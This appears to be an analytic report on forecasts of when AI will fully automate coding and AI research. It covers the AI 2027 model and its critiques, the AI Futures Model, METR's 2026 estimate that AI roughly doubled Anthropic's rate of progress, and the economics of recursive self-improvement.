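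FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz wrote in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that the largest difference was over feedback. Training relies on human ratings or automatic tests, and for a project that takes people six months, he found it hard to see how a company could gather examples or check results much faster. He also doubted that an AI able to make small changes would learn to make 20,000-line changes by continuing the same trend. He expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic had relied on a fall of about fiftyfold. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) added that real-world experiments can take weeks or months however fast the code gets written.

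A contributor to *Comments on AI 2027* raised an objection that applies to all three columns. He or she argued that lists of gaps have been an unreliable way to forecast AI, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and find new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent pointed out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but conceded that people once thought an AI that mastered chess would have to be generally intelligent. FutureSearch did at least allow more than a year for unlisted gaps, while Jurkovic allowed three months.

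The last row below adds each forecaster's judgement about everything the models leave out, including geopolitics and the economy.

| Median year for a superhuman coder (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
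| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### A curve that reaches infinity in 40 months

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even before AI began helping with research. In those runs of the simulation, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next three take 3.6, 3.24 and about 2.9. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series,

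T(n) = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

where T₀ is the length of the first doubling. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches ten times T₀. With a first doubling of four months, every later doubling, however many there are, fits inside 40 months.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Time if each takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
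| 5 | 8 hours | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 131 work-years | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | 137 million work-years | 160 months | 39 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic's own figure of 4.5 months gives a limit of 45 months, so the curve would pass any required horizon by December 2028, counting from March 2025. Lifland's required horizon of ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, but less than eight on the accelerating curve.

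The starting point matters just as little. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the model's most thorough critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, described how a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI with that horizon would need 36 extra doublings. These would take more than 13 years on a steady exponential, but they take about eight months on the accelerating curve to Lifland's ten-year threshold. The most common arrival date in the test was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035 because many runs used other curves.

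Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that this result exposed a fault. AI can't speed up its own development when it can't do a task lasting a minute, so the model shouldn't have applied the acceleration until horizons were at least minutes long. He didn't think the fault affected the published forecast, which always started at 15 minutes. That is fair for the starting point, but the published runs were also insensitive to the required horizon, which nobody knew to within a factor of a thousand.

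### Was the curve justified?

titotal's main complaint was that such an unusual curve needed strong support and had very little. The original write-up offered four arguments. One was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove it. Another was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which could equally reflect a one-time gain or a move to a faster but steady exponential.

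The other two arguments concern long tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because an amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long one calls for years of experience, and because there are far fewer examples of long projects to train on. Mowshowitz agreed with Lifland and Jurkovic, arguing that someone who can sustain an effort for a year has already solved most of the problems that make a ten-year effort hard.

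In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their reasoning about the curve had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given the curve more than 45%. Their main reason is that an AI much more capable than people would succeed at tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would be infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend has to bend upwards eventually.

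This argument is weaker than it looks. A horizon is infinite only if the AI maintains an 80% success rate on tasks of every length. The original write-up itself noted that people succeed less often as tasks get longer, and an AI could beat them at every length while showing the same decline. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, we can't infer from that when the bend begins or how sharp it is. If the first doubling starts in March 2025 and takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2027. With a 10% reduction the date is December 2028, and with 5% it is September 2032. In his first reply, which Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland admitted that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary".

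titotal also objected that the simulation treated both the 10% and the 15-minute starting horizon as exact. Lifland had by then released a revised version that allowed the 10% to vary, and this moved the median by only a month. The median is a poor guide to the effect, though, since uncertainty about the curve mostly changes how many runs end very early or very late. The fixed starting horizon was a smaller problem. If METR's figure was wrong by a factor of two, that would cost one doubling, or 4.5 months at most.

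### Where the text and the code differed

Some of titotal's criticisms were about how clearly the write-up described the model. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The code used dates chosen by each forecaster instead of that curve, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in a table. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates, and agreed to make this clearer.

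The fit had its own problem, because the early part of an S-curve doesn't show where the curve will level off. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the existing scores, which would mean that AI never reaches 1.5. Neither ceiling is convincing. RE-Bench's creators had estimated ceilings for all seven of its tasks, including the five used in the forecast. These averaged 1.67, well above the scores of the time but below 2.0. Mowshowitz thought the point hardly mattered, and he was right about the simulation, because its code didn't use the fit.

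The same confusion affected a graph the authors shared as AI 2027's prediction. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier, though the model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from the model. The graph left out METR's two earliest data points and, in the website version, showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland checked the curve against simulation runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, and accepted that it wasn't representative.

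titotal found the most consequential error by running the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. The cause was largely a bug. For a multiplier that rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the authors had meant the halfway value to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Averaged with computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, this made overall progress at the halfway point about 2.0 times the normal rate instead of 1.4. Fixing the bug moved the median back by about nine months.

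After the fix, the accelerating curve matched the past much better and the exponential matched it worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the good match was luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

### Six curves through the same points

titotal's broadest objection would stand even if the code had been perfect. METR had published only 11 data points, and the model had at least nine parameters. titotal drew six curves that could each be defended as fitting the data, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

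| Assumption about the horizon | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 model's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently and never becomes infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
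| Progress levels off | never | never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo said they liked this part and would happily have published it themselves. Mowshowitz thought that the authors, if anything, had shown too little uncertainty. The second row is the AI 2027 model's own curve, including its bug, with one author's best guesses. The forecasts in the first two rows have already failed for the lower threshold. Jurkovic's month and a half is about 250 hours of work at 80% success, and Naam's figure for Mythos Preview in March 2026 was about four hours.

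The two sides still disagree about whether a model like this is worth having. titotal thinks a model needs a firm theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone bases life decisions on it, and says that people have already based such decisions on AI 2027. Lifland answers that nobody can avoid making forecasts about AI. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how soon AI will change the profession, even if they refuse to name a probability. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

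Mowshowitz largely agreed with Lifland and accused titotal of judging a forecast by the standards of physics. He would have kept the simpler first method, widened the uncertainty and used the list of gaps only as a prompt for thinking. He thought the criticisms changed the dates but not the fundamental findings.

But the first method's median, with Lifland's inputs, moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones by the authors themselves. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. That still supports the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility, but a reader who relied on the output published in April 2025 would have thought a superhuman coder more likely than not by the end of 2027. Lifland's overall forecast held up better, because he had moved it to 2030 to allow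 for mistakes he hadn't found.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's replacement model forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. It ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company doubles it by training with twice as much computing power, or by finding a method that needs half as much for the same result.

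The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model uses METR's trend to calculate how much effective compute would produce that horizon, then simulates when the leading company will have that much. The date is later if growth in chips, staff or investment slows, and earlier if AI makes the company's research more productive.

To simulate the research, the model uses an equation from the economics of growth:

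growth rate of software efficiency = R / S^β

S is how efficiently the company's software turns computing power into capability, and R is research effort. The exponent β stands for ideas becoming harder to find. When efficiency doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the growth rate the same. Research effort is the company's output of experiments multiplied by its research taste. Automated coding increases the number of experiments, but only until the company runs short of computing power to run them.

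AI's research taste also improves with effective compute. In the model, AI replaces each researcher as soon as its taste is better than theirs. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and quickly later. The model reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when AI matches the best human researcher.

The new model predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from modelling more carefully how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding. The group said its views had changed more because of modelling improvements than because of new evidence. Since the same people can move the date by several years by rewriting their model, the true uncertainty must be wider than any single version shows.

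The forecasters also adjust their models' results. Lifland's simulation gave a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model, which gave a later date.

### The changes of 2026

By April 2026, METR had a new task suite and results for Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

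A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes moved the date. Going from four hours to a work-year takes about nine doublings, and each now takes a month and a half less, which brings the date forward by about 13 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. So perhaps two thirds of the shift comes from METR's measurements, and the rest comes from one person's impression of a model.

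In August the group went further and questioned whether to use a required horizon at all. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this approach's weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve get vastly different dates. The shape of the curve had also been titotal's main complaint about the first model.

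They added two other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They also published a simpler version that needs only three numbers:

months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

U is the uplift today, U* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the time uplift minus one takes to double. Subtracting one leaves only the speed that AI adds, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

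The authors found it somewhat encouraging that revenue, uplift and the time horizon all gave similar dates. This is less impressive than agreement between three separate forecasts, because each method only sets the effective compute required. The same model, with many inputs chosen by the same three people, then determines when a company reaches it. Their overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, if companies go as fast as technically feasible.

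### Which inputs are measurements

In the April 2025 model, only the 15-minute starting horizon came straight from a measurement. The doubling time was a compromise between measured trends, and the shape of the curve, the research multiplier and the required horizon were judgements. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, a range of nearly 14 doublings. Those doublings would take about five years at a constant 4.5 months each, but only about 13 months on the accelerating curve. Assuming an accelerating curve could therefore make uncertainty about the required horizon matter much less to the forecast date.

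Even where the authors had data, it didn't always give a clear estimate. Lifland used records of falling AI prices to estimate how long it would take to make a capable coder cheap and fast, and got about seven months. In December 2025 the authors found a mistake in his reasoning. The corrected calculation gave nine months from one set of data and nearly two years from another.

The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that only some of the values in its second model are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The uplift formula shows the effect of those guesses. Each row below changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs and keeps his other two.

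| Input changed | New value | Basis for the new value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | May 2028 |
| Uplift today | 1.04 | low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downwards | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today | 4 | average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | growth in Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
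| Uplift needed | 32 | the full model's median | September 2028 |

The uplift needed for an Automated Coder is the hardest of the three to observe in advance, but raising it from 20 to 32 delays the Automated Coder by only about four months. This is a real improvement on the required horizon. Today's uplift matters far more. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between the result of METR's experiment and the average estimate of Anthropic's employees. Using METR's low figure delays the Automated Coder by about two years, and using the employees' average brings it forward by about eight months. But researchers can measure today's uplift, unlike the horizon at which AI could replace a programming team.

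## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

Until the autumn of 2026, the evidence on current uplift came mostly from small experiments and employees' impressions of their own work. On 5 November METR published better evidence, a study of Anthropic's internal records. But METR set out to measure acceleration, a different quantity that is usually smaller than uplift.

### Faster people and faster progress

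Uplift concerns the people who use AI, while acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole are improving than in some earlier period.

Suppose a research project takes ten days: five to write the code and five to wait while an experiment runs on the company's chips. If AI lets people code five times faster, the coding takes one day and the project takes six. The programmers have an uplift of 5, but the project goes only about 1.7 times faster. If s is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and u is the uplift on that share, then

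acceleration = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

However large u becomes, the acceleration can't exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 2 in this example. The programmers could start a second project while they wait, but that project would need chips too, and if the chips are always busy, its experiment would also have to wait.

Acceleration can also have causes other than uplift. A company may speed up because it hired more people, bought more chips or found a better way to train models. Epoch AI, for example, attributed the faster progress it had found to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So finding out how much AI speeds up AI research requires measuring the acceleration and then working out how much of it AI caused.

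### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen interviews. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of gains from better algorithms, internal staff surveys, and figures for training compute, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

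The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise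 unchanged pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

| Way of estimating the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's estimate, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos | about 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

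The philosopher Ord made the objection in the fourth row. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that larger runs tend to bring a one-time improvement. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It had the compute figures, which Ord lacked, but couldn't publish them. Even on Ord's reading, progress is 40% faster than before.

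The result for all developers' models matters more for forecasts, which concern the frontier of AI rather than one company's record. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, so that its doubled pace overstates how much faster the frontier is moving. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparing them misleading. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined the question using public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced.

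Taking all the evidence together, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some of the team disagreed. Those in the majority wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good result looks like.

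METR gives reasons why even this might be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was a quarter below a normal rate, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.4. The index is also weighted towards tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks. But the index has sometimes understated what models can do in practice. METR's example, in Rodriguez's account, is that scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

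### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. Little published evidence supports it. Apart from compute, the obvious alternative causes are a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez says any of these might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. She adds that the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

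The timing of the speedup is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems, because METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when progress first sped up, and that AI's share has grown since. The interviews are slightly stronger evidence. One researcher said that Anthropic had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

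Claude mostly works as an assistant in this research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident about them.

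METR's figures can be used to calculate several quantities that are easy to confuse. The table below assumes an acceleration of exactly 2 and takes the 80% to mean that AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0. The last two rows also assume that growth in computing power supplied half of the earlier progress and continues at the same rate. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same split in their 2025 model.

| Comparison | How many times faster |
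|---|---|
| All progress now, against the rate before October 2025 | 2.0 |
| All progress now, against progress now without AI's help | 1.7 |
| Software progress now, against the rate before October 2025 | 3.0 |
| Software progress now, against software progress now without AI's help | 2.1 |

Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI multiplies its rate of progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Software progress has to speed up more than total progress because the contribution from computing power has not sped up. If computing power supplied less than half of the earlier progress, the last two figures would be lower.

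This affects comparisons with *AI 2027*. Rodriguez suggests that the world may be a few months ahead of the scenario, in which the speed-up that METR found doesn't happen until early 2027. But the scenario's multipliers, 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, describe how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, so the figure to compare with them is 2.1. On these assumptions, Anthropic was about on schedule in October 2026.

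### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

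This makes criticism of the published numbers less decisive than usual. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but also that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

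METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

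Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy.

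That policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

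Anthropic then changed its position twice in documents for its stock-market listing. On 2 November it warned investors that it might reach the threshold soon. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing, also quotes the company's admission that it had failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that on 10 November Anthropic said the threshold should count as already reached.

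The November filing should not be treated as a second measurement that confirms METR's, because Anthropic based the decision partly on what it expects from its next models, as Rodriguez notes. Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR's central estimate puts the company at the threshold relative to its earlier pace, but at about 1.7, below the threshold, relative to what it would achieve today without AI. Anthropic is also about to sell shares and may benefit from looking fast, although crossing the threshold commits it to expensive security measures.

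### Shares of work and lines of code

The companies publish their own, simpler measures. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from roughly zero in February. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*, explains that leading means doing a task while people only supervise and give high-level direction. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and said that Claude never worked fully autonomously.

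If AI takes over 26% of tasks and all tasks take equal effort, people have 74% of the work left to do. The company would then work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), provided that supervision takes no time and staff time is the only limit. Supervision does take time and chips are limited, so the real gain from these tasks is probably smaller. Even a factor of 1.35 is well below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI. This is consistent with METR's finding that most of the speed-up comes from Claude assisting people with the rest of the work.

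OpenAI's "automated research intern" is even weaker evidence about acceleration. Neither its definition nor the company's published success rates show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will be ready. OpenAI might gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time if its work is quick to check, or very little from a reliable one if a lack of chips is holding up experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code as they had before coding agents. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

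Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, then applied several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. Every model gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He describes this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

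One case discussed in response to Kwa shows why the number is hard to interpret. Suppose each research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each takes half of a researcher's time. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend all day on the other work and produce twice as many results. Those results would need only twice as much code, so the researcher would have no use for eight times as much.

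Anthropic's engineers did write eight times as much code, so one of these assumptions must be wrong. They may be using code in place of other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. That would be a real gain, but smaller than eightfold. Or the code may be longer than it needs to be, or serve projects that weren't worth doing when code took more work to write. Kwa's assumption about quality rules out these last two explanations, which are the ones Anthropic itself raises in its caveat.

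### What employees report

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures than any of these. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's.

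A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 shows how inaccurate such impressions can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. They had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

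Those developers used tools from early 2025, and the slowdown has since ended. The figure of 1.04 in the previous section's table comes from METR's newer data and is probably too low, partly because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The gap between how much people thought AI helped and its actual effect may last longer than the slowdown did, since nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without AI. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor of 1.5, their estimate of 12 becomes 8. But no one has tested them, and the error could be larger for people who stopped working without AI long ago.

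METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. The review applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months after the review, METR concluded that this kind of acceleration was probably under way.

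We can't tell from METR's November result whether the staff are right, because many levels of uplift could produce the same acceleration. In the formula at the start of this section, AI's factor of 1.7 could come from an uplift of 12 on 44% of the work or an uplift of 3 on 60% of it. It couldn't come from an uplift of 1.04 on any share of the work, so if METR is right about Anthropic, forecasters shouldn't use 1.04 as the company's uplift.

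The choice between an uplift of 3 and one of 12 still makes a large difference to a forecast. Kokotajlo's formula, with October 2026 as the starting point and his other two inputs unchanged, predicts the Automated Coder in February 2028 for an uplift of 3 and in February 2027 for an uplift of 12.

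## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up, and the November 2026 forecasts built on it

METR's November report estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026. A forecast for 2027 also depends on whether that pace keeps rising. Better AI helps researchers build still better AI, but each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an intelligence explosion depends on which of these two effects is stronger. Economists have a short formula for working that out.

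### The feedback formula

The AI Futures Model contains a simple version of the formula. The general version is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, which the AI Futures Model writes as S, and β (beta) again stands for ideas becoming harder to find. R is research input, meaning all the people, AI and experiments that go into improving the software, and c is a constant. The new exponent, λ (lambda), describes how much extra input helps. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is lower, the rate rises by less, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

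As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy equipment. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling A doubles the amount of research those chips can do. R is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

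growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows one case of each, with a first doubling that takes 12 months, and then repeats the accelerating case with a shortage of chips.

| Case | Exponent on A | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 31 months |
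| λ = 0.5, β = 1 | −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 87 months |
| λ = 1, β = 0.5, chips for experiments fixed | −0.1 | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 | 53 months |

In the fast case, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, so all the doublings together fit within 41 months. The same arithmetic made the accelerating curve in the 2025 model reach infinity. In the slow case, progress slows even though AI does all the work. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

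The last row assumes that research input combines AI labour and experiments as labour^0.4 × experiments^0.6. If the company can't run more experiments, doubling its AI labour raises R by only 32%. The exponent on A then falls from λ − β to 0.4λ − β, which is enough to change explosive growth into a gradual slowdown. If labour couldn't replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers would add nothing because they would be waiting for chips.

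Nobody knows how well labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices as inconclusive. By one estimate, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. The world's stock of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so progress can stay fast even if the feedback loop alone is too weak to sustain it, but only while companies keep buying chips.

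### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors tried to work out which side of the line AI research is on. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- The return to research, λ/β, is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this at 1.
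- The gain in capability from better software comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The gain in research from better AI is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. The authors had almost no evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would need to be.

If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive.

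To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The authors concluded that the loop wasn't yet strong enough but appeared to be strengthening. They also thought that the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and that research would gain less than staff productivity because labour is only one of its inputs.

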